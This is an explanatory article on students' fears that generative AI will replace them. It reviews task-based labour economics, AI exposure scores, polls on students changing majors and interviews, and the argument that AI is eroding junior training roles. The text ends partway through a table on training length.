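# Students' Fears of Being Replaced by Generative AI, and the Debate over Automation in Education

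## Jobs, learning and teaching: what might be replaced

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to a request, usually typed in ordinary language. Its best-known form is the chatbot, which runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue or answer almost any passage. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Students soon used it to write essays, employers tried it on office work, and both groups began to ask what would be left for people to do.

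"Replacement" in that debate can mean AI taking over the jobs students are training for, the essays and problem sets by which they learn, or the work of teachers. The ambition to automate teaching goes back to the mechanical teaching machines of the 1920s.

Jobs, learning and teaching differ in what is lost when software does the work. An employer who pays for a report wants the report, so the employer loses nothing if software writes a good one cheaply, though the analyst who used to write it may. A lecturer usually sets an essay so that students will do the reading and arguing that go into it, and a chatbot that writes the essay for them defeats that purpose, however good the result. Teaching falls between the two. Pupils could in principle get explanations from anyone or anything that explains well, but a teacher also notices which pupils have stopped trying.

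Codified knowledge connects the concerns about jobs, learning and teaching. It is knowledge that has been written down and can be learned from texts, such as the syntax of a programming language or the rules of double-entry bookkeeping. Tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which client's figures to distrust, is gained by practice and hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records, call codified knowledge "the core of formal education". They suggest, as one possible mechanism, that AI substitutes for it more easily than for what senior staff have learned on the job. This is uncomfortable for students because schools teach and test codified knowledge, new graduates have more of it than of anything else to offer an employer, and language models have learned from much the same texts.

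The Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranked American college majors by how exposed their graduates' occupations are to AI that produces language. Computer teacher education came third and mathematics teacher education fourth, both ahead of accounting. Only about one graduate in ten thousand studied computer teacher education, so its exact rank deserves little weight. The note does not establish whether a high rank means that AI will do these graduates' work or help them do it.

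The line between codified and tacit knowledge also moves. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. For decades this kept much work in human hands, because programmers had to specify every step in advance and could not automate a task that nobody could spell out. Today's AI systems instead infer patterns from examples, and Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that they can therefore acquire tacit knowledge too. Generative AI's early strength in codified knowledge is thus no reason to assume that its abilities end there.

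### A job is a bundle of tasks

Most economists of technology now start from the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that machines take over tasks. Autor and Thompson give the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff and keeps up with research. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out the standard framework, in which firms assign each task to a worker or a machine. As machines improve or get cheaper, they take over more tasks, while new tasks appear for people (the review's examples include app developers and drone pilots).

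A job is a bundle of tasks, so software that reads X-rays perfectly would not abolish radiologists. But a job can disappear before a machine can do all of it, because employers can regroup the tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes how existing bundles can break apart and their tasks regroup. If software takes half the tasks of each of two analysts, an employer can merge the remaining tasks into one job. The other job is then lost, even though no machine could do all of either analyst's work. Economists call the loss of jobs or job openings to technology "displacement".

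The effect of automation on a job also depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that both seemed likely to disappear in the early computer era. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so employment fell by 32% while wages rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost the difficult tracking and pricing calculations and kept the counting and stocking. Many more people could do that work, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%. A student who asks only whether AI will automate an occupation would miss this difference.

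### Substitution and complementarity

Substitution happens when AI does a task in place of a person, so the task needs fewer hours of human work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives the example of live translation software replacing an interpreter at a public event. Complementarity happens when AI makes a person's work more productive or valuable, so the person is still needed, sometimes more than before. The paper's example is an analyst who needs software to produce a report.

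Most cases fall somewhere between the two, and Steele and Cruz show how with a standard formula from economics. An occupation turns out reports, *Y*, from technology, *A*, and human work, *H*:

$$Y = \left[0.5A^{\rho} + 0.5H^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Substitution is easy at ρ = 0.8 and hard at ρ = −1. With 10 units of each input, output is ten reports in both cases. If an AI upgrade then doubles the effectiveness of the technology, so that *A* counts as 20, output rises to 14.8 reports where substitution is easy, but only to 13.3 where it is hard, because the analysts become the bottleneck.

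That difference looks minor, but the difference in human work is large. Suppose the clients want ten reports and no more. Solving the same formula for *H*, the firm now needs 6.7 units of analysts' work if substitution is hard and only 1.8 if it is easy. Even the complementary technology has cut a third of the hours. Now suppose that clients find reports cheaper and order 13.3 of them. The firm is back to needing all ten units in the hard case, and 7.3 in the easy one. So complementarity protects employment only as far as customers want more of the product. (Economists know the optimistic version as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of a fuel can raise total consumption of it.)

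*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted several million freelance job postings from an online platform into 116 clusters of skills, and classed each cluster by whether a language model could substitute for the skills, complement them or do neither. It tracked demand through September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. Postings in the substitutable clusters, mostly writing and translation, fell 25% relative to the unaffected ones. The complementary clusters showed no significant change as a group, though machine-learning work grew by 24%. Postings for novices fell in the complementary clusters, so a field can be complementary to AI and still offer less work to beginners.

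A tool that helps workers can later replace them. In an experiment that Steele and Cruz cite, AI that suggested replies helped call-centre agents resolve 14% more problems per hour, and less-skilled agents gained most. But Autor and Thompson note that in chess, teams of a human and a computer beat either one playing alone only for a brief period, until adding a human no longer helped. They suspect customer service may be going the same way.

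### What an exposure score measures

The most influential measure of how much AI might affect each job comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024. It uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters, and separately OpenAI's model GPT-4, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's AI exposure is the average of its task scores.

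A junior analyst might have ten tasks. Four would score 1 (perhaps drafting summaries or writing routine code). Four would score 0.5 because somebody would first have to connect the model to the firm's own data. Two would score 0, such as setting up equipment for a client visit.

$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0}{10} = 0.6$$

Eloundou and colleagues also give double weight to the tasks that O\*NET marks as core. If only the four tasks that score 1 are core, the analyst's exposure rises to 0.71. If only the two that score 0 are core, it drops to 0.5.

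If the ten tasks take equal time and AI exactly halves the time spent on the four it can speed up unaided, the analyst saves 20% of the working week, or 40% with the extra software. The true savings could be larger, because a task counts as exposed only if AI at least halves the time it takes. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the job, or of its hours, will disappear. The score also doesn't separate substitution from complementarity, since Eloundou and colleagues define exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". The analyst might lose the job, or keep it and handle more clients. A high score is also not evidence that any employer has adopted the technology.

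Counting tasks that need extra software as 0.5 is a convention, and exposure scores depend heavily on it. The analyst's exposure is 0.4 if those tasks count as 0 and 0.8 if they count as 1. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, varied the weight in the same way for the whole American workforce. Using the original scores, they found 5.5 million workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 when such tasks count as 0, 36.2 million at the usual 0.5 and 74.1 million at 1. They call the weight "a choice that no data can settle", since it concerns how much credit to give software that does not yet exist.

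Updating the ratings also changes the scores of particular jobs. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, with recent news and research as context, and adjusted the results to reflect actual use of the chatbot Claude. The share of workers above 0.5 fell modestly, from 27.7% to 23.0%. But the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. If the newer index is right, a student who used the 2023 scores to choose between those careers would have ranked them the wrong way round.

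*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for caution. The original scores describe what models could do in early 2023 and how Americans organise their work. Lists of tasks also omit the judgment, trust and relationships that jobs also depend on, a weakness Eloundou and colleagues had acknowledged. When another team repeated the procedure with three newer models, average exposure varied 3.6-fold across the models.

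Researchers keep using the scores because they roughly rank every occupation, which is enough to sort occupations into more and less exposed groups and compare what happens to each.

### Relative decline and pre-trends

Such comparisons usually end in a statement of relative decline, which is how far one group has fallen behind another. It is easy to mistake this for the number of jobs lost. Imagine 100 young workers in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones, and three ways the next few years could go:

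| What happens | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Relative decline of exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs disappear | 100 → 81 | 100 → 100 | 19% |
| Both groups grow, at different speeds | 100 → 105 | 100 → 130 | 19% |
| Ten people end up in the other group | 100 → 90 | 100 → 110 | 18% |

The relative decline is how far employment falls short of the level it would have reached had it kept pace. In the second row, 105 is 19% below 130. Only the first row shows an overall loss of jobs. In the third, total employment is unchanged, but the ten workers who moved count twice, as a loss on one side and a gain on the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the best-known real figure, also 19%, for American workers aged 22 to 25. It combines a fall of about 11% in the more exposed occupations with a rise of about 10% in the rest.

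A comparison can also mislead if it starts too late to show a pre-trend, which is a difference between two groups that was already developing before the supposed cause appeared. Suppose exposed jobs were level with the others in 2018, 4% behind in 2020, 8% behind in 2022 and 12% behind in 2024. They lost ground at the same rate before and after ChatGPT came out in 2022, so AI may have contributed nothing. A chart that began in 2022 would leave out the earlier losses and make it look as if they started with ChatGPT.

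AI could still have contributed even if the gap was already widening. If the gap had grown from 8% to 20% by 2024, the earlier trend would account for four of those twelve percentage points. AI could explain the other eight, but so could anything else that changed at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find this kind of divergence before ChatGPT in their own data, particularly around the COVID-19 pandemic.

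### Earlier fears of technological unemployment

People feared that machines would put them out of work long before computers existed, and some of them were right. Factories quickly ruined Britain's handloom weavers after 1815, and Autor and Thompson note that five decades of industrial innovation passed before working-class living standards began to rise. Economists usually answer such fears by pointing to the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. About 60% of American workers in 2018 held jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But new work seldom goes to the people who lost the old, and Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became computer programmers. Forecasts of automation have varied widely with the method. Teutloff and colleagues cite one from the 2010s that put about half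 of American workers in occupations at risk, and another that assessed individual tasks and found fewer than 10% of jobs in the OECD's mostly rich member countries at high risk.

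## What students say they fear

Students have to choose a degree before anyone knows which forecast of automation is right. In American polls, most young adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but fewer expect serious harm to their own prospects. Between a tenth and a sixth of students say they have already changed their field of study because of AI, and 3% of young adults say they have lost a job to it. Surveys that seem to disagree often measure different things.

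### The country's jobs and one's own

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and asked the broadest question, whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 73% of those under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

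That rise brought young adults level with older adults. In the same survey, 74% of people aged 30 to 49 expected fewer jobs, as did 72% of those aged 50 to 64, many of whom will retire well before the 20 years are up. Young adults stand out more for how fast their general mood about AI has changed. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%.

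Pew's respondents under 30 include many people who never went to college, and the question is about the whole economy. A student who expects fewer jobs in 2046 could still expect to find one in 2028.

The Harvard Youth Poll, a twice-yearly survey of Americans aged 18 to 29, asks more directly about respondents' own lives. Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) contains the exact questions that pollsters asked 2,040 people from 3 to 7 November 2025. When asked how much of a threat AI posed "to your job prospects", 26% said a major threat, 33% said a minor one and 23% said none. The institute's summary, *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), combines the first two groups and reports that 59% see AI as a threat, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. If only major threats count, AI's lead over outsourcing shrinks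 to 26% against 22%.

The pollsters also asked whether AI would create more opportunities "for you" or take them away. Of those polled, 44% expected to lose opportunities and 14% to gain them, while most of the rest expected no change or didn't know. College students answered similarly, with 45% expecting a loss. Yet about 70% of college students in Harvard's 2025 polling saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, according to Gecker and Sanders's Associated Press report *Meet a 20-year-old student who changed her major to marketing* (2026). Many students seem to see AI as a threat without expecting it to take away their own opportunities.

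Harvard asked about AI again in fall 2026, with different wording. Of 2,024 people who answered between 30 September and 7 October, 64% called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 59% and 26%, because financial security is broader than job prospects. Peck and Talev (2026), in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, report that 79% called rising prices a serious threat, and 68% each said so of trade wars and the power of large corporations. Only 9% of respondents thought the country was heading in the right direction, so some of the 64% probably reflects general pessimism.

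People who already have jobs worry much less about losing their own. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier but far below the 71% of all adults who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs. Workers can judge the threat by the tasks they do every day, but most students have no career yet and may have to rely on the general outlook for jobs.

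### Thinking about a switch and making one

In October 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education nonprofit, surveyed 3,801 students about their own plans. They published the results in April 2026. According to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 2,368 of the students were studying for a bachelor's degree and 1,433 for an associate degree, which usually takes two years. All had volunteered to take surveys through an opt-in online panel. Pollsters can adjust such a panel for age or sex, but not for whatever else makes volunteers unusual.

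Gallup asked students how much thought, if any, they had given to switching subjects because of AI's possible effects (Zhang and Johnson, *AI has students rethinking their majors*). Axios's *AI is making college students change majors* reported that 14% said a great deal and 33% said a fair amount. Axios and others described the combined 47% as nearly half of students. The 14% is the firmer number, since "a fair amount" of thought could mean a month of agonising or a few conversations with friends.

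The answers varied widely by subject. Among vocational students, 71% had thought at least a fair amount about changing majors, as had 70% of technology students. The figures for business, the humanities and engineering were between 52% and 54%. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* gives the lowest figure, 34%, for both health care and the natural sciences. Men (60%) were much more likely than women (38%) to have considered a change.

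Gallup did not mention fear in its question, so a business student drawn to machine learning by high salaries would also count as having thought about changing major because of AI. Figures on completed switches suggest that such motives matter. Overall, 16% of the students said they had already changed field because of AI, with the highest shares among vocational students (26%) and technology students (25%). Gallup grouped students by their field at the time of the survey, so these figures show where the switchers ended up. The programmes where students were most likely to consider leaving therefore also had the highest shares of students who had already switched because of AI, though some may only have moved from one technology major to another.

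Students who are more pessimistic about AI aren't necessarily more likely to change their plans. In Harvard's 2025 poll, 48% of young women expected AI to take opportunities away from them, compared with 40% of young men. But in Gallup's survey, men were more likely to be rethinking their majors, and 21% of them had switched, compared with 12% of women. This is probably partly because more men study technology and engineering.

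EAB, a consultancy that sells research, technology and advice to colleges, surveyed recent high-school graduates in February and March 2026 for *The New Path to Enrollment* (2026). The sample included 9,516 people, 89% of whom had enrolled in college for the first time in fall 2025, according to Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication. Among these new students, EAB reported, 42% expected AI to influence their career choice and about 10% had already changed their planned major because of concerns about it. Gallup found that 42% of bachelor's students had thought at least a fair amount about changing major. The two figures are not comparable, because EAB's can include students who hope to build AI systems.

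EAB also asked students to pick from ten words the ones that best described their feelings about AI and their careers. Half chose "uncertain" and 13% "optimistic". The survey's co-author Pam Royall said in an interview on the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station, that some students were heading for data science and engineering, while others were backing away from technology, business or creative subjects that they thought AI might automate. EAB has a commercial interest in colleges' anxiety about enrolment, and told them in its press release that they "must prove" they prepare graduates for the change. But EAB's figure of 10% is lower than Gallup's 16%, as one might expect from students who had been in college for only a few months.

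In May 2026 CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026), a business news channel and an online survey company, also found that 10% of students had switched field because of AI. Another 29% were considering it. Many more held a dark view of the job market: 56% said that AI had made them more pessimistic about it, and 65% thought AI was taking opportunities away from entry-level workers. Students seemed readier to adjust within a field than to leave it, since 49% had considered changing which skills they concentrate on. (Just 8% had switched to a skilled trade or were actively planning to, although another 24% sometimes thought about it.)

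When CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) repeated the survey in August, 39% of those in school had considered changing their field of study or coursework, the same as the May total. But the share of students who said AI had made college less worthwhile fell from 62% in May to 33% in August, when 30% said AI had made it more worthwhile. Students are unlikely to have changed their minds that much in three months. A change in the question's wording or answer options is a more likely cause, so neither figure is strong evidence of how many students think their degrees are losing value. CNBC and SurveyMonkey's summaries give no sample size for either survey.

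The highest figure comes from Monster, a company whose business depends on job-seekers. Its *2026 State of the Graduate Report* (2026) found that 89% of more than 1,000 recent and soon-to-be graduates in the United States worried that AI could replace entry-level roles, up from 64% a year earlier. The statement is easy to agree with because it sets no date, concerns entry-level roles in general and requires only that AI *could* replace them.

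### Expectation and experience

Few young Americans say they have lost a job to AI. The news site Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed a representative sample of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 from 29 July to 4 August 2026 (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). Only 3% said an employer had replaced them with AI. Another 24% said they knew someone who had been replaced, and 61% said they knew no one.

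| What the question was about | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs in the country over 20 years | Adults under 30 | 73% expect fewer | McClain and Park |
| AI replacing jobs, as a threat to one's long-term financial security | People aged 18 to 29 | 64% call it serious | The Harvard Crimson |
| AI as a threat to one's own job prospects | People aged 18 to 29 | 26% major, 33% minor | Harvard Institute of Politics |
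| Thinking about changing major because of AI | College students | 47% at least a fair amount | Axios |
| Having changed field because of AI | College students | 16% | Gallup |
| Having changed planned major because of AI | First-year students | About 10% | EAB |
| Having lost a job to AI | People aged 18 to 34 | 3% | Talev |

Axios led its report with the 27% who had lost a job to AI themselves or knew someone who had. That number fits easily with the 3%. Suppose that 3% of young people had lost a job to AI, that these cases fell at random, and that each respondent knew the work history of nine others. The chance of knowing at least one person who had lost a job would be

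$$1 - 0.97^{9} \approx 0.24$$

which is the share the poll found. Real friends are not a random sample, so the match is only an illustration. But it shows how a fairly rare event can become something that a quarter of people have come across, and a story about a friend may do more to shape a student's expectations than any statistic.

Even the 3% depends on what people believe about their employers' reasons, and they may be wrong. Talev notes that research suggests AI accounts for a smaller share of job losses than the poll implies, and Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, remarked that it is easy to blame "one faceless thing". But a question about losing a job does not cover what students fear most, which is not being hired in the first place. Graduates who are not hired because firms have stopped filling junior posts have lost no job, and they may never learn the reason. In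 the same poll, 35% thought that finding a job now would be very difficult and 43% somewhat difficult. The 3% is therefore poor evidence that students' fears are groundless.

### Students in other countries

American students may be more pessimistic than students elsewhere. Semafor reported a Gallup poll in which 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 thought it was a good time to find a job where they lived, 21 points lower than among Americans aged 55 and over. In other OECD countries, young people tend to be more positive about the job market than older people. The question was not about AI, but the result is a reason not to assume that students elsewhere share the fears recorded in American polls.

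The widest international survey supports that caution, but the CFA Institute, which commissioned it, sells a professional qualification for investment analysts and presents such certificates as a route to better jobs. For the institute's *2026 Graduate Outlook Survey* (2026), a research firm questioned 9,000 students and recent graduates aged 18 to 25 between 18 March and 6 April 2026. The United States, Britain, India and China supplied 1,250 each, and the rest came from Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Spain, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Hong Kong. Overall, 59% saw AI and automation as barriers to landing the role they wanted, down from 67% in 2025.

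The CFA Institute also asked respondents to name their single biggest career concern, and only 11% chose disruption from AI or automation, the same share as the year before. More chose competition from peers (16%), a lack of jobs in their preferred sector (15%) or low pay (13%). Another 11% named AI screening of job applications, a fear about how employers choose among candidates. Three-quarters felt confident of securing a professional job. So AI seems to worry most of these students without being their main concern, at least on average across eleven very different places.

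In Britain, 27% of undergraduates said their education was not preparing them "very well" for a future with AI, according to a report covered in Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI*. The report argues that students "often overestimate the scale and immediacy of automation risk". It notes that most employers expected to hire as many entry-level staff as before, or more, over the next three years. But a bachelor's degree in England usually takes three years, so a student who has just started one will be looking for work at about the time that forecast ends.

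The CFA Institute's poll covered eleven markets, none in Africa, and the other polls with questions about AI covered only Americans or Britons. These polls provide no evidence about African students, many of whom will enter quite different labour markets.

### What the fear consists of

Interviews give a better idea than percentages of what worried students imagine will happen, though they cover far fewer people. Gecker and Sanders spoke to Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old at Miami University in Ohio who had switched from business analytics to marketing. She thought software could now do the statistics and coding she was learning, and wanted to build skills in conversation and critical thinking instead. Ben Aybar, a computer science graduate of the University of Chicago, applied for about 50 jobs without getting an interview and went on to a master's degree. He had also found part-time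 work advising companies on AI.

Timperman's move shows how hard it is to find a field safe from AI. Marketing graduates might well become market research analysts, an occupation whose exposure score rose sharply in Mouchel and colleagues' update. She may still be right about the value of working with people.

Farooqi, Pu and colleagues studied such worries more systematically at the University of Toronto. For *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they surveyed 28 computer science students and interviewed 25 of them for about 15 minutes each. They recruited students through flyers in a university building and referrals from earlier participants, so the study cannot show how common any view is among students in general.

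The 28 students rated eight statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint. The average for "I am stressed or anxious about my future career prospects because of AI" was 4.54, slightly above neutral. Farooqi and colleagues report that 23 students gave it a 4 or higher but only 11 gave it a 5 or higher, so 12 chose the midpoint. The other five chose a lower rating.

The same figures can be used to estimate how worried those 11 were. An average of 4.54 across 28 students means that the scores added up to 127. The twelve students at the midpoint account for 48 points and the five below it for at most 15, which leaves at least 64 points for the remaining 11, or an average of at least 5.8 out of 7. The overall average is middling because it combines a minority with strong anxiety and classmates who were mostly neutral.

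In the interviews, the students worried mainly about junior jobs. Thirteen of the 25 said that AI had discouraged them from software engineering or development, and seven thought it could easily replace people who build websites. One said, "With AI's help, one senior developer can do three junior developers' jobs". Regrouping tasks in this way can eliminate a job before a machine can do all of it. Another student, a software engineering intern, thought the field was too varied for AI to replace entirely but still expected AI to take the entry-level roles.

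Some students hoped further study would protect them from being replaced. One had added a physics major to work on quantum computing, reasoning that the physics would be harder for AI to replace than the programming. Several undergraduates saw graduate school as a way into safer work or a fallback if they could not find a job. Two students were fairly optimistic. One thought AI made too many mistakes to compete with people, and the other expected firms that became more productive to hire more staff, in line with the Jevons paradox.

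For international students, failing to find work can mean leaving the country. Farooqi and colleagues interviewed seven, and six felt pressure to get a job in order to secure permanent residence in Canada. Graduate school is a less useful fallback for them because it costs them more and delays the job on which their residence depends. Eight of the 18 domestic students said they felt safer than they would have as foreigners. International students who tell a poll that they worry about AI may therefore be worried partly about immigration rules.

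Students in China had a similar worry about their own prospects but disagreed about whose subject was in danger. Xie, Li and Cheng (2025), in *Between Regulation and Accessibility*, interviewed 15 undergraduates at one of the country's most prestigious universities in July and August 2024, for about an hour each. On jobs, the students expressed more anxiety than confidence. Science and technology students tended to worry about the prospects of those in the humanities and social sciences, who in turn worried about the scientists. Yuheng, a humanities student, thought programmers might well face unemployment, whereas AI could not replace humanistic care. Luyi, who argued the opposite, expected AI to replace many liberal arts students and saw little for scientists and engineers to fear yet. (Both names are pseudonyms.)

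Both of them may have been making the same mistake. People know the judgment and awkward cases their own subject involves, but in other subjects they mostly see the finished product, such as an essay or a working program, which AI can imitate. This is a guess that Xie and colleagues did not test, but it would also help explain why many more people expect AI to destroy jobs in general than expect it to destroy their own. Luyi's confidence rested on the belief that ChatGPT was not yet good enough to threaten technical jobs. In the later Toronto study, two computer science students already thought AI was better than a junior developer.

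These students believed in their subjects but still worried about their own prospects. Luyi felt pressure from the many other developers competing for the same work, and said that AI itself was not the threat. This is consistent with believing in the field, which can flourish while some of its graduates fail to get in. The CFA Institute likewise found that more young people worry mainly about their peers than about automation.

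### Anxiety that spurs effort and anxiety that impairs it

Psychologists distinguish facilitating anxiety, which improves performance, from debilitating anxiety, which interferes with it. Farooqi and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues applied this distinction to students' feelings about AI. Wang's team looked at intrinsic motivation, which is interest in the subject itself, and extrinsic motivation, which comes from rewards such as a good job.

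Students who worried more that AI would replace them in their future jobs had higher extrinsic motivation, so Wang and colleagues classed this worry as facilitating. Anxiety about having to learn AI lowered both extrinsic and intrinsic motivation, especially intrinsic, so they classed it as debilitating. A student can easily have both anxieties at once, since fear of being replaced is often the reason for taking an AI course that the student then comes to dread.

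The Toronto answers fit the facilitating account fairly well. Students agreed most strongly, with an average of 4.82, that they had learned or wanted to learn new computer science skills because of AI. The average was 3.21 for having left a field or considered leaving, and 2.61 for having decided against courses they had wanted to take. Anxious students mostly seem to have added to their plans without giving much up. One had chosen to specialise in AI only because of its effect on the industry. Farooqi and colleagues suggest that even the pressure to learn AI may be facilitating, because students think the skill will make them employable. However, they did not measure performance, so they cannot show that anyone studied better as a result.

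Other students' fears seemed closer to the debilitating kind. A first-year student in Toronto asked about the whole degree, "is this even worth it?" Ava Lawless, a data science student at the University of Virginia, told Gecker and Sanders that job reports left her feeling "a bit hopeless". Advisers had given her no firm answer, and she was considering switching to studio art, reasoning that if she was going to be unemployed, she might as well do something she loved.

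Facilitating anxiety can still lead students to poor choices, because it makes them work harder without helping them decide what to work towards. Several of the Toronto students were moving towards AI because they believed it was more secure than software development. One graduate student who planned to work in AI was already worried that too many others had made the same choice.

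## The case that AI is closing the way into knowledge work

Some economists and technology executives make the same argument as the Toronto students who expected AI to take the junior jobs. Junior office work consists largely of tasks that follow written rules and that a senior colleague can check, and AI now does many of them cheaply. A firm that needs fewer juniors can simply hire fewer, so the people who lose out are those who don't yet have a job. And because juniors learn their profession by doing this work, a generation that never does it can't supply the next experts.

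The argument doesn't depend on AI replacing experienced lawyers or engineers. Many who make it think AI makes such people more valuable, at least for now.

### Junior work is easy to check

Graduates typically start as research analysts, programmers or administrative assistants, doing fairly standard tasks, as Fairlie and Wu (2026) note in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives examples such as drafting a standard confidentiality agreement or writing a short program to clean up data. He describes a "supervision threshold" below which people, including most new graduates when they start, compete with AI and can't reliably tell when it is wrong. People above it can see that an unusual business needs its own contract wording, or that a piece of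 AI-written code has a subtle security flaw, so they can use AI to oversee far more work than before.

AI is good at checkable tasks partly because of how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Checkable work also suits beginners, because a law partner can find the mistakes in a trainee's contract review faster than she could do the review herself. So the work that firms can safely give novices tends to be the work that developers can most easily train AI to do.

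Firms can test this part of the argument on their own work. This part would be wrong if finding the AI's mistakes took as long as doing the job, or if firms with the tools kept giving the work to juniors. So far much of the support is anecdotal. Garicano quotes a newspaper report of a technology executive who had stopped hiring programmers below a level they usually reach after three to seven years. The report is evidence of what one executive believed, but not of whether the AI did the work well.

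### Firms can cut hiring without dismissing anyone

Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts, and each year 15 leave and 15 join. If AI reduces the number it needs to 90, the firm can hire five people that year instead of 15. Hiring falls by two-thirds without any layoffs.

The following year, if the firm still needs 90 analysts, it has to replace the 13 or 14 who leave, and hiring almost recovers. A single improvement in AI therefore causes one bad year for graduates, and hiring stays low only if the number of analysts the firm needs keeps falling. This is why people who hold this view put so much weight on the pace of AI progress.

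Fairlie and Wu cite earlier research showing that firms may respond to new technology by reducing hiring before they lay people off. The decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in occupations exposed to AI also came mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving. This is consistent with AI closing the way into knowledge work, but firms also cut hiring when interest rates rise or sales fall, so the pattern alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

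This step would be weaker if experienced workers in the same occupations lost ground just as quickly, or if junior hiring recovered while firms' use of AI kept growing. A third test is whether new graduates are struggling to find work. Fairlie and Wu examined American unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when most new graduates enter the job market. They found no spike compared with previous summers, even after adding graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This is evidence against the claim that graduates in general are already shut out. It is weaker evidence about the jobs they get, since a graduate who settles for work in a café counts as employed.

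### First jobs as training

Even if firms still need experienced staff alongside AI, they often won't train them, for a reason the American economist Gary Becker explained. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 teaching a graduate skills that raise her output by $40,000 a year at any firm in the industry. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her almost all of that $40,000 as extra pay. The first firm must match the offer or lose her, and either way it recovers little of its money. Each firm does best by hiring people others have trained, and if they all try this, too few people get trained.

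Professional firms have got round the problem by making training pay for itself. Garicano notes that a law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which more than covered the associate's salary. The associate accepted less than the work was worth and learned the profession in return. If AI does the review, the associate no longer has that work to exchange for training. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University, says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

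Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain mathematically. A simplified version shows how it works. A junior has no savings, works unpaid during training and can leave at any time. Once fully trained, the junior can produce and earn *K* dollars a year. Training lasts *T* years, and both sides discount future money at a rate *r*. The firm has to pass on its knowledge gradually, because a junior who learned everything in the first month would leave in the second. To keep the junior, the firm must hold the junior's output after *t* years to

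$$K e^{-r(T-t)}$$

Output then grows at exactly the rate at which future money loses value, so each year of training is worth the same to the firm today. Over the whole period the firm gains

$$K\,T\,e^{-rT}$$

Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the junior has to start out knowing less. The best compromise is *T* = 1/*r*, and the junior then starts with an output of *K*/*e* (*e* ≈ 2.718), or about 37% of a fully trained worker's.

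AI sets a floor, because nobody will pay a junior for work that AI does almost free. If *K* is more than *e* times the floor, the firm's preferred starting point is already above it, and training lasts as long as before. If *K* is less than that, the firm has to teach more at the outset and has less left to sell, so training gets shorter. With a discount rate of 20%, the results are:

| What AI does | Floor | Output when fully trained | Length of training | Firm's gain |
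|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $100,000 a year | 5 years | $184,000 |
| Basic junior work | $60,000 a year | $100,000 a year | 2.6 years | $153,000 |
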